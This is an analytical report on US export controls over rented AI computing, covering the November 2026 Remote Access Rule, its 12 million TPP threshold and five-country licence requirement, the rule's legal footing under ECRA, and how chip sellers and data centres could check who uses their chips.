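On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, promised to publish a formal notice and said a replacement would follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

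Meanwhile, the rule's text stayed in the regulations. In January 2026 BIS amended a paragraph on licence reviews that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten, and left other parts of the rule in place. Companies could reasonably rely on the announcement, but it was easier to reverse than a repeal would have been, and they did not know what the replacement would require.

BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 on chips used to train AI models, the warning Baker McKenzie described. A seller could need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train a model for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who supported such training could also need one under section 744.6. A seller who thought such a use was highly likely counted as knowing about it.

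The guidance explained how existing controls applied and created no general duty to identify customers. It did not require a licence for the rental if the Shanghai company was training a shopping assistant. The Malaysian data centre would probably not have known if the company was secretly working for Chinese military intelligence.

For the next 18 months, the rules BIS enforced treated large and small commercial rentals the same. A Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could again buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers. No country allocation limited the supply, and buyers did not have to promise to keep foreign developers from training the largest models. The new control on closed weights did not apply in practice.

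Tencent made its deal with Datasection when BIS had not yet issued the promised replacement for the rule. Chinese customers who reserved capacity years ahead risked new rules arriving long before their contracts ended.

### Remote users of the H200

BIS did set conditions on remote users in January 2026, but it applied them to data centres in China. The rule, published on govinfo, required exporters seeking the new case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to show that the sales would not delay American orders. The total computing power of the chip's exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of that sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test every shipment.

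Several further conditions concerned people who would use the chips over a network:

- The exporter had to give BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks.
- It had to list the intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- Military and military-intelligence users, and companies on certain American blacklists, could not have remote access.
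- A buyer that rented out the chips could not pass on model weights trained on them to a user missing from the licence, unless BIS agreed.
- It also could not give the barred users access to a model trained on the chips, even indirectly.

These conditions went further than the identity checks of 2024 because they also covered the model produced with the computing power. Their obvious weakness was that the American exporter had to get its information from the Chinese buyer, which had little reason to disclose a military customer.

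The result was also inconsistent. To buy H200s, a data centre in Shanghai had to disclose its Chinese cloud customers to BIS, while a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy faster chips and rent them to the same customers without disclosing them. BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies seeking to install their own H200s abroad. A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of getting permission to own the chips in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, where it could rent better ones without needing permission. Beijing then blocked imports of the H200, so the conditions on remote users had little chance to be tested.

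## What does the November 2026 remote access rule require?

BIS announced its replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 November 2026, 18 months after promising one. The Remote Access Rule went on public display the next day and took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register. It is an interim final rule, so BIS can still change it in response to public comments, which it accepts until 19 January 2027. The comment period does not delay compliance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

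In its press release, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, so an "SI model" is an AI model.

### A licence for the chips, not for the rental

The main part of the rule is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies.

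The licence covers the supply of the chips, not the rental itself. The supplier to the data centre therefore needs the licence, or the data centre's operator does if it changes how it uses chips it already has. The Shanghai company in the earlier example does not need a licence, but fewer data centres will be able to take it on as a customer. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply, according to National Law Review (2026).

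The control also applies to chips that no restricted company will use, if they are going to a data centre that serves restricted companies above the threshold. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company and then orders another 5,000 for customers in Europe. On a literal reading, the seller needs a licence for those 5,000 as well. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

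### Which chips, and where

Section 744.24 covers the servers in entry 4A090 and the AI chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory. It also covers certain related items that BIS lists elsewhere, such as some encryption hardware, as well as the software and technology that go with all of these.

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. American controls still apply to them under the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment.

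A foreign server maker also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into its own product. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Under section 744.24, resellers cannot use that exemption if they have reason to know that someone will put the product to a restricted use.

The section covers data centres in any foreign country, including close American allies. It does not cover data centres in the United States, as National Law Review explains, because nobody has exported their chips and the EAR define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. A provider could rent the Shanghai company 5,000 H100s in Texas without a licence under this section, but would need one to install 1,000 in Tokyo for the same customer. This is an odd result for a rule meant to limit Chinese access to American computing power. One possible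 defence is that American officials can more easily investigate a provider in the United States, and section 744.6 still bars it from supporting weapons work.

### Counting to 12 million

The number of chips that fit under the threshold depends on the model. The table uses National Law Review's approximate TPP figures.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest number above 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
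| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

Under the limit, a data centre could rent at most 757 H100s to restricted companies, for a total of 11.98 million TPP. With GB200 racks, it could rent at most four, for a total of about 10.4 million TPP.

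These amounts are small for the industry. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a small buyer could have imported 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. That limit applied to shipments, while the new one applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of when the chips arrived. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to cross the new threshold would use about one megawatt.

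The threshold also limits how large a model a customer can train in a reasonable time. Suppose a restricted company rents 758 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip again manages 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit rate:

758 chips × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is roughly a ninth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The company would have to train for a little over two years to match GPT-4's total, and for more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights would have begun.

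INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is well above the threshold. Its 32 GB200 racks come to 32 × 2,592,000 = 82.9 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. (The earlier figure of 91 million used Epoch AI's conversion to H100s, which rates these chips slightly higher.)

The total appears to cover all of a data centre's restricted customers combined. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s from the same site, the site would exceed the threshold even though neither company would on its own.

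An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the total also covers "linked data centers". These sites share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the links between them are only digital. A customer might avoid the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 3,500 chips, since none of the operators would be above the threshold. This might work for running finished models or training several smaller ones. But training one large model across five sites would be difficult, and connecting the sites to do it might make them count as linked data centers.

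### Customers behind the customer

Section 744.24 covers computing power provided "to or for" restricted companies, so it also applies to indirect arrangements, such as a reseller in Kuala Lumpur renting 1,000 H100s and passing them on to the Shanghai company.

In the explanatory preamble published with the rule, BIS extends the licence requirement to models that others train. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know that an unrestricted customer is using the data centre to train, help train or provide a model for a restricted company.

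Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a customer-service model for a bank in Beijing. The bank is restricted, so a seller who knows about the arrangement when supplying the chips needs a licence, even though the French developer is not restricted.

The words about providing models could have a much broader effect. If the French developer trained a general model for its own business and later sold it to thousands of customers, including one with headquarters in Beijing, it would, on a literal reading, be providing a model to a restricted company. It is unclear how much of the developer's computing power should count towards the 12 million in that case. BIS could settle the question after the comment period by limiting this part of the preamble to models that a developer trains to order.

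### What a seller has to find out

The licence requirement applies only if the supplier has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of the transaction. A note to section 744.24 adds that suppliers should obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS.

These checks must cover any "direct or indirect ownership or control" of the data centre's customers by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the customer is not a restricted company. For example, a firm headquartered in Singapore with a minority shareholder in Beijing would not normally be restricted, but the checks should still identify the shareholder. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". It presumably has in mind arrangements like the Kuala Lumpur company set up by the Chinese developer with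 the hard drives.

If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier can overcome this presumption only by resolving the doubt before going ahead. This gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, but it does not guarantee that their answers are true.

As with other end-use controls, BIS can also inform a company that a particular shipment needs a licence, either by letter or by amending the regulations.

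### When the chips stay put but the use changes

Suppose a Malaysian data centre lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local banks. In 2027 the banks leave, and the operator wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to the Shanghai company. The operator needs a licence from BIS, even though nobody is selling or moving the chips.

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies to whoever has the chips when the use changes, even if they had no part in the original export. Without this provision, a data centre could buy chips to serve an acceptable customer and switch to a Chinese one the next day.

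The Malaysian operator may not know the American rules, so suppliers who ship chips without a licence on or after 19 November must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission. They must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks, according to National Law Review. The same rule applies to an operator that bought its chips before that date, but it gets no such notice from its supplier.

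### The exclusion for recommender systems

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which are AI tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, based on things like a user's past purchases. A Chinese shopping site can therefore run its product suggestions on any number of chips in Malaysia, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS online.

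Systems that generate new content do not qualify. TikTok's system for choosing the next video might qualify, but a tool that wrote advertisements or made videos would not. The word "exclusively" makes it risky for a customer to train a chatbot at night on a recommender cluster's spare capacity.

Law firms describe the exception slightly differently. Holland & Knight describes it as covering computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for recommender systems, while WilmerHale describes it as covering a data centre that provides computing power only for such a system. The difference would matter to an operator with two Chinese tenants, one running a recommender on 2,000 H100s and the other training a language model on 500. Under Holland & Knight's reading, only the 500 count, and the operator stays below the threshold. Under WilmerHale's, all 2,500 may count.

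### Ninety days for existing tenants

Many Chinese companies were already renting above the threshold when the rule took effect. A data centre that provided "significant" computing power to them before 19 November must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

The data centre must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025. At that pace, it would have to apply by about 17 December, less than a month after the rule took effect. A rush of applications could make the wait longer.

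The legal basis of the deadline is unclear. Section 744.24 requires licences for exports, reexports and transfers, but an operator that continues an old rental on the same chips may not be doing any of these. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift and does not define "significant", although BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. The most obvious way to enforce the deadline would be to stop the data centre from buying more chips, but that might not worry an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

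Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is also uncertain which existing arrangements get the 90 days. A contract signed but not yet in use probably does not qualify, because the provision covers data centres that were already providing the service. If so, Moonshot's planned cluster in Indonesia, due to start operating in 2027, would have needed a licence from the outset.

Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

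### Five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This is a list-based control, so it applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips may end up with prohibited users. According to Jones Day, the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

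The rule has an exclusion for recipients that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. A supplier that uses this exclusion must send BIS monthly reports with detailed information about the products. By late November, BIS's home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, linked to instructions for these reports, with a warning that they might change.

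The exclusion removes only the country requirement. American companies that rent to restricted companies abroad are still subject to section 744.24. Oracle could therefore bring chips into Malaysia for most customers without a licence, but it would generally need one to install a large cluster there for ByteDance. The table shows how the two requirements combine, assuming the supplier knows who the customer is and the data centre has no other restricted customers.

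| Data centre and purchase | Licence because of the country? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, 500 H100s for a local bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s for the Shanghai company | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s for the Shanghai company | No, but the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan, 15,000 B200s for Tencent | No | Yes |
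| German company in Germany, 700 H100s for the Shanghai company | No | No |
| American company in Texas, 5,000 H100s for the Shanghai company | No | No |

One caveat to the German case is that BIS now says a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. That rule has no 12 million threshold.

End-use controls usually leave a gap, because a smuggler can lie about what a chip is for. The country requirement helps fill it, since an application for a chip going to Kuala Lumpur gives officials a chance to ask questions before the chip leaves. Every locally owned buyer has to apply for a licence, including one serving a local bank. The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries, since the American companies can usually install chips without waiting for a licence. That advantage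 may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has also talked about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad.

The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports from them or adding companies to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA. Holland & Knight describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies.

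Chinese companies can also get computing power by designing their own chips and having them made abroad. BIS therefore narrowed the ways chip factories and packaging firms can show that a customer's advanced chip is not subject to these controls.

### What is left of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Remote Access Rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. It ended the worldwide licence requirement, the country allocations and the control on closed weights, including weights made abroad with American chips. BIS also removed the low-volume exception, the standing authorisations for data centre companies, and the partner exception, along with that exception's condition on renting out chips for the largest closed training runs.

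BIS kept two parts, one of which is an exception for manufacturing. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), this exception lets suppliers send chips without a licence to private companies that will develop, produce or store such items. The recipient must be outside Macau and the D:5 countries and must not be a restricted company.

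The other part matters more for rented computing. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS kept that extension, and the worldwide reach of the Remote Access Rule, which replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, depends partly on it. Without it, a chip that went straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan might not be subject to the EAR, and section 744.24 would then not apply.

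Older controls also remain. BIS restored the country-based licence requirements from before January 2025, which cover China and most of the Middle East. Suppliers still need a licence to send chips to restricted companies elsewhere. In May, BIS (2026) had reminded exporters that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied even though BIS had promised not to enforce that rule.

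A data centre in Poland is no longer subject to a national allocation. It can buy any number of chips without a licence, provided it can show its supplier that it does not rent too many of them to restricted companies.

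## Does the Commerce Department have the legal power to control rented computing?

The Bureau of Industry and Security can enforce the Remote Access Rule only as far as the Export Control Reform Act allows, and the act does not mention remote access. It gives the government power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under American jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. It also covers certain activities of Americans anywhere in the world, but only if they relate to a short list of subjects such as nuclear explosives, missiles and foreign military intelligence.

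BIS can control a Malaysian company's rental of chips to a commercial AI developer in Shanghai only by tying the rental to an export, reexport or transfer of the chips, because the company is not American and is not helping to build a missile. ECRA and the EAR both define an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user. The dispute is therefore over whether a chip's end use or end user changes when a restricted company starts using it remotely while the chip stays in its rack.

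### New chips, new uses and old tenants

BIS has a good legal case when someone ships new chips to a data centre. The shipment is an export or reexport whatever the chips are for, and ECRA requires the Commerce Department to list end uses that threaten national security and restrict exports for those uses. BIS has controlled goods by end use for decades. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), since restricted companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips.

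BIS's case is weaker when the chips are already in the data centre and only the customer changes. When the Shanghai company replaces a Malaysian operator's bank customers, BIS would say the end use has changed from serving banks to serving a restricted company. The operator could answer that the end use is still to run a cloud data centre. It could add that the end user has not changed either, because the EAR define an end user as someone abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and the Shanghai company never receives the chips.

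BIS probably has the better argument on end use, because its controls have long depended on how an item will be used. But in the usual examples the machine's task changes, as when a pump moves from a dairy to a weapons plant, while the rented chips may do the same kind of arithmetic for the bank as for the Shanghai company.

The 90-day deadline for existing tenants is even harder to defend, because nothing changes when a rental continues. However, BIS could add an operator to the Entity List for ignoring the deadline.

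### BIS's earlier position

BIS's advisory opinions are the obvious evidence that the Commerce Department lacks this power. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still reported that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. Congress passed ECRA nine years after the 2009 opinion without overturning it, so a challenger could argue that Congress accepted BIS's view, although letters to individual companies are weak evidence of what Congress intended.

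The opinions also leave BIS some room to control rented computing. In 2009 it said that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, but the new licence requirement applies to whoever supplies the chips to the provider. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

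BIS also supported a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models by remotely accessing advanced chips, according to Latham & Watkins. This counts against BIS already having this power, but agencies often ask for explicit powers to avoid a lawsuit, and a senator's recent opinion is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means.

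A more serious objection, raised by WilmerHale, is that the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service provided by non-Americans, while ECRA's separate power over activities covers only Americans. If serving a new customer counts as transferring the machine, BIS could control almost any service that a foreigner performs with controlled American equipment. For example, a Malaysian laboratory might need a licence to test samples for a new client on an instrument it has owned for years.

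BIS can reply that ECRA expressly covers transfers by foreigners, and that it is regulating what happens to the chip. Regulating a holder who had no part in the original export is normal when the holder reexports the item by sending it somewhere else. It is a bigger step when the holder keeps the chip where it is and only accepts a new customer.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill that BIS supported would add remote access to ECRA as a fourth activity the government can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under American jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location.

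Two further conditions limit the definition. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", so the definition would presumably not cover someone who took reasonable care but unwittingly used a controlled machine. The bill keeps the existing standard of intent for criminal liability, so negligence would not be enough for a prison sentence if that standard requires more. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The word "could" sets a low bar, and the bill does not specify what evidence the Secretary needs.

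Under the bill, BIS could require licences for remote access itself and punish both the user and the provider. BIS would no longer need to call a new customer a transfer. It could also control rentals inside the United States, because the definition does not require the item to be abroad. The Shanghai company's 5,000 H100s in Texas, which section 744.24 does not cover, could then need a licence.

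Under the bill, controls would take effect only once BIS wrote regulations naming the items, users and purposes that need a licence. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of the risk, the method and the likely economic effects, but would not need their approval. Latham & Watkins points out that the power would extend well beyond AI chips, to a wide range of items under the EAR.

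The House passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the current bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

McCormick and Senator Ron Wyden had introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025, with one cosponsor from each party. It gives more detail about the dangers, including AI models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights. In March 2026 it was still awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee, and neither version had become law by 18 November.

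Congress often attaches stalled bills to the annual defence bill, but that bill also met opposition. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July and that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Its summary of the House bill's technology provisions includes AI incident reporting and quantum computing but not remote access. If the Remote Access Security Act has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

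### What "for an entity" meant in 2023

BIS makes a separate claim about rentals that began before the new rule. Since 17 November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they are "for an entity" that is a restricted company. BIS now says that these words cover a data centre if a restricted company is its "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that the company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power.

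This test depends on a share rather than an amount, so it gives different results from section 744.24. The table assumes that the supplier knows who the customers are.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to restricted companies | Licence under the 2023 wording, as BIS reads it? | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400, to one company | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 400 each, to two unrelated companies | Probably not, as neither uses more than half | Yes |
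| 5,000 | 2,000, to one company | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 3,000, to one company | Yes | Yes |

BIS's reading is reasonable for a data centre that buys chips to fill a particular order. The Indonesian company that served INF Tech reportedly bought its chips only after finding that customer, so one could say in ordinary English that it bought them for INF Tech. The reading is less natural for an operator that bought chips for general use and later found that one Chinese tenant was using 51 per cent of them. The words "for an entity" do not suggest a 50 per cent threshold.

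BIS's statements from 2023 are the best evidence against its reading. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* quotes BIS in October 2023 as being concerned about China's use of rented computing and saying that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". BIS was discussing its 2022 controls, so it could argue that the new wording had already dealt with part of the problem. But BIS made the remark in the same document that introduced that wording, and it is hard to see why it would still be looking for a response without mentioning that it had just adopted one.

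BIS's guidance from May 2025, which Mondaq summarises, also suggests that a licence was not already required whenever a Chinese company was the main user. BIS warned suppliers about possible weapons and military-intelligence uses, when it could have told them that all such cases needed a licence.

Suppliers also had reason to doubt that the 2023 requirement was still in force. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into another section in January 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule four months later, companies were unsure whether the older requirement had been suspended too. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement had not been suspended, but Mondaq describes that guidance as about companies that receive chips and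 does not mention companies that rent them.

### The invitation to confess

BIS says that companies that broke the 2023 requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", a report of their own suspected violation. BIS normally counts such a report in a company's favour when it sets a penalty. But a supplier that discloses a sale to a data centre with a Chinese tenant gives BIS evidence against itself for a sale that may not have been a violation.

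If BIS is right, a supplier that stays silent could face a civil penalty under ECRA of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million for a $100 million server sale. The government generally has five years to bring a case, so sales from late 2023 are open to penalties until late 2028.

National Law Review objects that BIS is applying the prohibition retroactively. Agencies generally cannot make new rules for past conduct unless Congress allows it, but BIS presents its reading as what the old rule always meant. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney writes that the earlier rules "arguably did not" prevent remote access. Legal 500 says more definitely that American export controls did not bar these rentals before the new rule. Law firms have clients who would benefit from this view, but BIS's own statements support it.

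In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if the reading unfairly surprises the people who must follow it. BIS would therefore probably struggle to collect penalties for most older sales, except perhaps where a supplier knew that a data centre was buying chips for one Chinese customer.

### How a court could get to decide

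A company that objects to a federal regulation can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down rules that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. But ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from that review. A challenger could still argue that BIS acted beyond any power Congress gave it, or that the rule violates the Constitution, though foreign companies operating abroad generally cannot claim constitutional rights.

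The argument that BIS has exceeded its powers rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court considered a challenge by Changji Esquel, a Xinjiang textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The court accepted that it could hear such a claim, but found the company unlikely to win because it had not shown a clear violation of ECRA. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that a challenger making this kind of claim must show the agency defied a specific prohibition in a statute. ECRA contains no specific prohibition on controlling rented computing.

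*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) helps challengers less than one might expect. The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute and told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. But it based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose review provisions do not apply here. A judge might think BIS has misread "in-country transfer" and still find the error not clear enough to strike down the rule.

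A company would have a better chance if the government prosecuted it for violating the rule. The judge would then have to decide whether ECRA covers what the company did, without deferring to BIS. *Loper Bright* would help the defence, because the court said that an agency's view deserves more respect when it has stayed the same, and BIS has changed its view. But few companies would break the rule on purpose to test it, particularly when they depend on BIS for other licences. No lawsuit against the rule appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

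The rule's authorship might also come up in court, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This probably does not make the rule invalid, because ECRA gives the basic power to the President, and the Commerce Department did issue the rule. But judges sometimes give weight to an agency's interpretation because of its expertise, and they have less reason to do so for BIS when other parts of the government wrote the rule.

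## Can sellers and data centres tell who is using the chips?

Even if BIS has the legal power to control rented computing, someone has to find out who is renting it. Before the Remote Access Rule, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud companies to check their customers, keep records and report high-risk ones. The requirement would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which officials would adjust to cover developers of the most advanced models but exempt most other customers.

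In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) considered how cloud providers could verify their customers' identities, classify the work they run and add up the computing power they use. Providers already add up usage for billing, but identity and type of work are much harder to establish.

### From the chip maker to the tenant

Several companies may handle a chip before a tenant uses it, although one firm often fills more than one of these roles.

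| Company | What it normally knows | What it has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | How many chips it sold, and to which server builder or distributor | Which data centre will get them, and whom it serves |
| Server builder | The buyer, the delivery address and the serial numbers | How the data centre checks its customers |
| Data centre owner | Who leases the space and how much power they draw | Who operates the machines, and for whom |
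| Cloud operator | Accounts, payments, chips rented, hours used and login addresses | Who owns the customer, and whether it is acting for someone else |
| Reseller | Its own tenants' contracts and payments | The same questions about each tenant |
| Tenant | Its owners and what it is running | Who the client is, if it is training a model for one |

The tenant has most of the facts the seller needs to decide whether to apply for a licence. National Law Review describes the seller's new duty as "two layers deep", because the seller must learn about its customer's customers. In the INF Tech case, two layers would have been enough for Aivres, which sold the servers to the Indonesian company that served INF Tech. Nvidia was one layer further away, and a reseller would have added another.

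Timing is also a problem, because a seller asks its questions before delivery, when the data centre may not have found all its tenants. The chips may then serve many customers over several years, and after the sale only the operator has a current customer list. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to ask whether the use has changed since installation, and whether the customer that signed the contract is the one that benefits from the computing.

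### Headquarters, parents and owners

The simplest check is to compare a customer's name and address with official blacklists. This would not have identified the Chinese developer with the hard drives, because the developer rented through a Malaysian company. A better check is to look for the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. But the Malaysian company's immediate parent was offshore, and many offshore registers do not show the public who owns a company.

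Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company, even if its papers name someone else. Finding them requires calculating indirect shares as well as checking documents. If a Beijing investor owns 60 per cent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 40 per cent of a Singapore cloud customer, the investor's indirect share is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent. American banks must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it. The investor would fall just below the ownership threshold.

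BIS's wording for data centre customers covers direct or indirect ownership and sets no minimum share. That would include the investor, but a large listed company almost certainly has a few shareholders in Hong Kong too. Read literally, the check would flag so many harmless customers that a data centre would have to decide for itself which ones mattered.

A data centre that rents to a reseller may identify the reseller correctly and still know nothing about the reseller's customers. The operator can make the reseller run the same checks and share the results, but a reseller has good reason to keep its customer list from a company that could take those customers. Payment records, login addresses and requests for technical help give the operator some evidence that doesn't depend on the reseller's word.

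### How well do similar checks work in banking?

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades, with more staff and supervision than most data centres have, and their experience is not very encouraging. Firms that set up companies for clients must follow similar identity rules in many countries. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested these firms by posing as customers and sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of them in 182 countries. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity documents.

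The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1 per cent, and probably about 0.2 per cent, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This figure does not count the criminals deterred by anti-money-laundering checks, so it probably understates how well the checks work.

In some ways, a data centre can vet its customers more easily than a bank can. A large cluster has few tenants, each worth millions of dollars, so the operator can afford to investigate every one. A customer that wants 1,000 H100s for a month is also easier to notice than one making an ordinary bank transfer. But the operator loses a large contract if it finds a problem, whereas a bank seldom depends so heavily on a single account.

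### What the provider can see

An operator can tell how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, and can measure their power use and the volume of network traffic, without reading the customer's data. The number of chips and the hours reserved limit how much computing a job can use. Running at their peak 16-bit speed for 30 days, the Shanghai company's 1,000 H100s could perform only about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a fortieth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, or a twentieth if they used 8-bit numbers. The operator can therefore use the reservation details to rule out a very large training run, as long as the customer is not also renting chips elsewhere.

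Power use can help show whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. In both cases, the chips pass data forward through the model to produce an output. In training, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. The update is limited by memory speed, so power use dips briefly while it happens.

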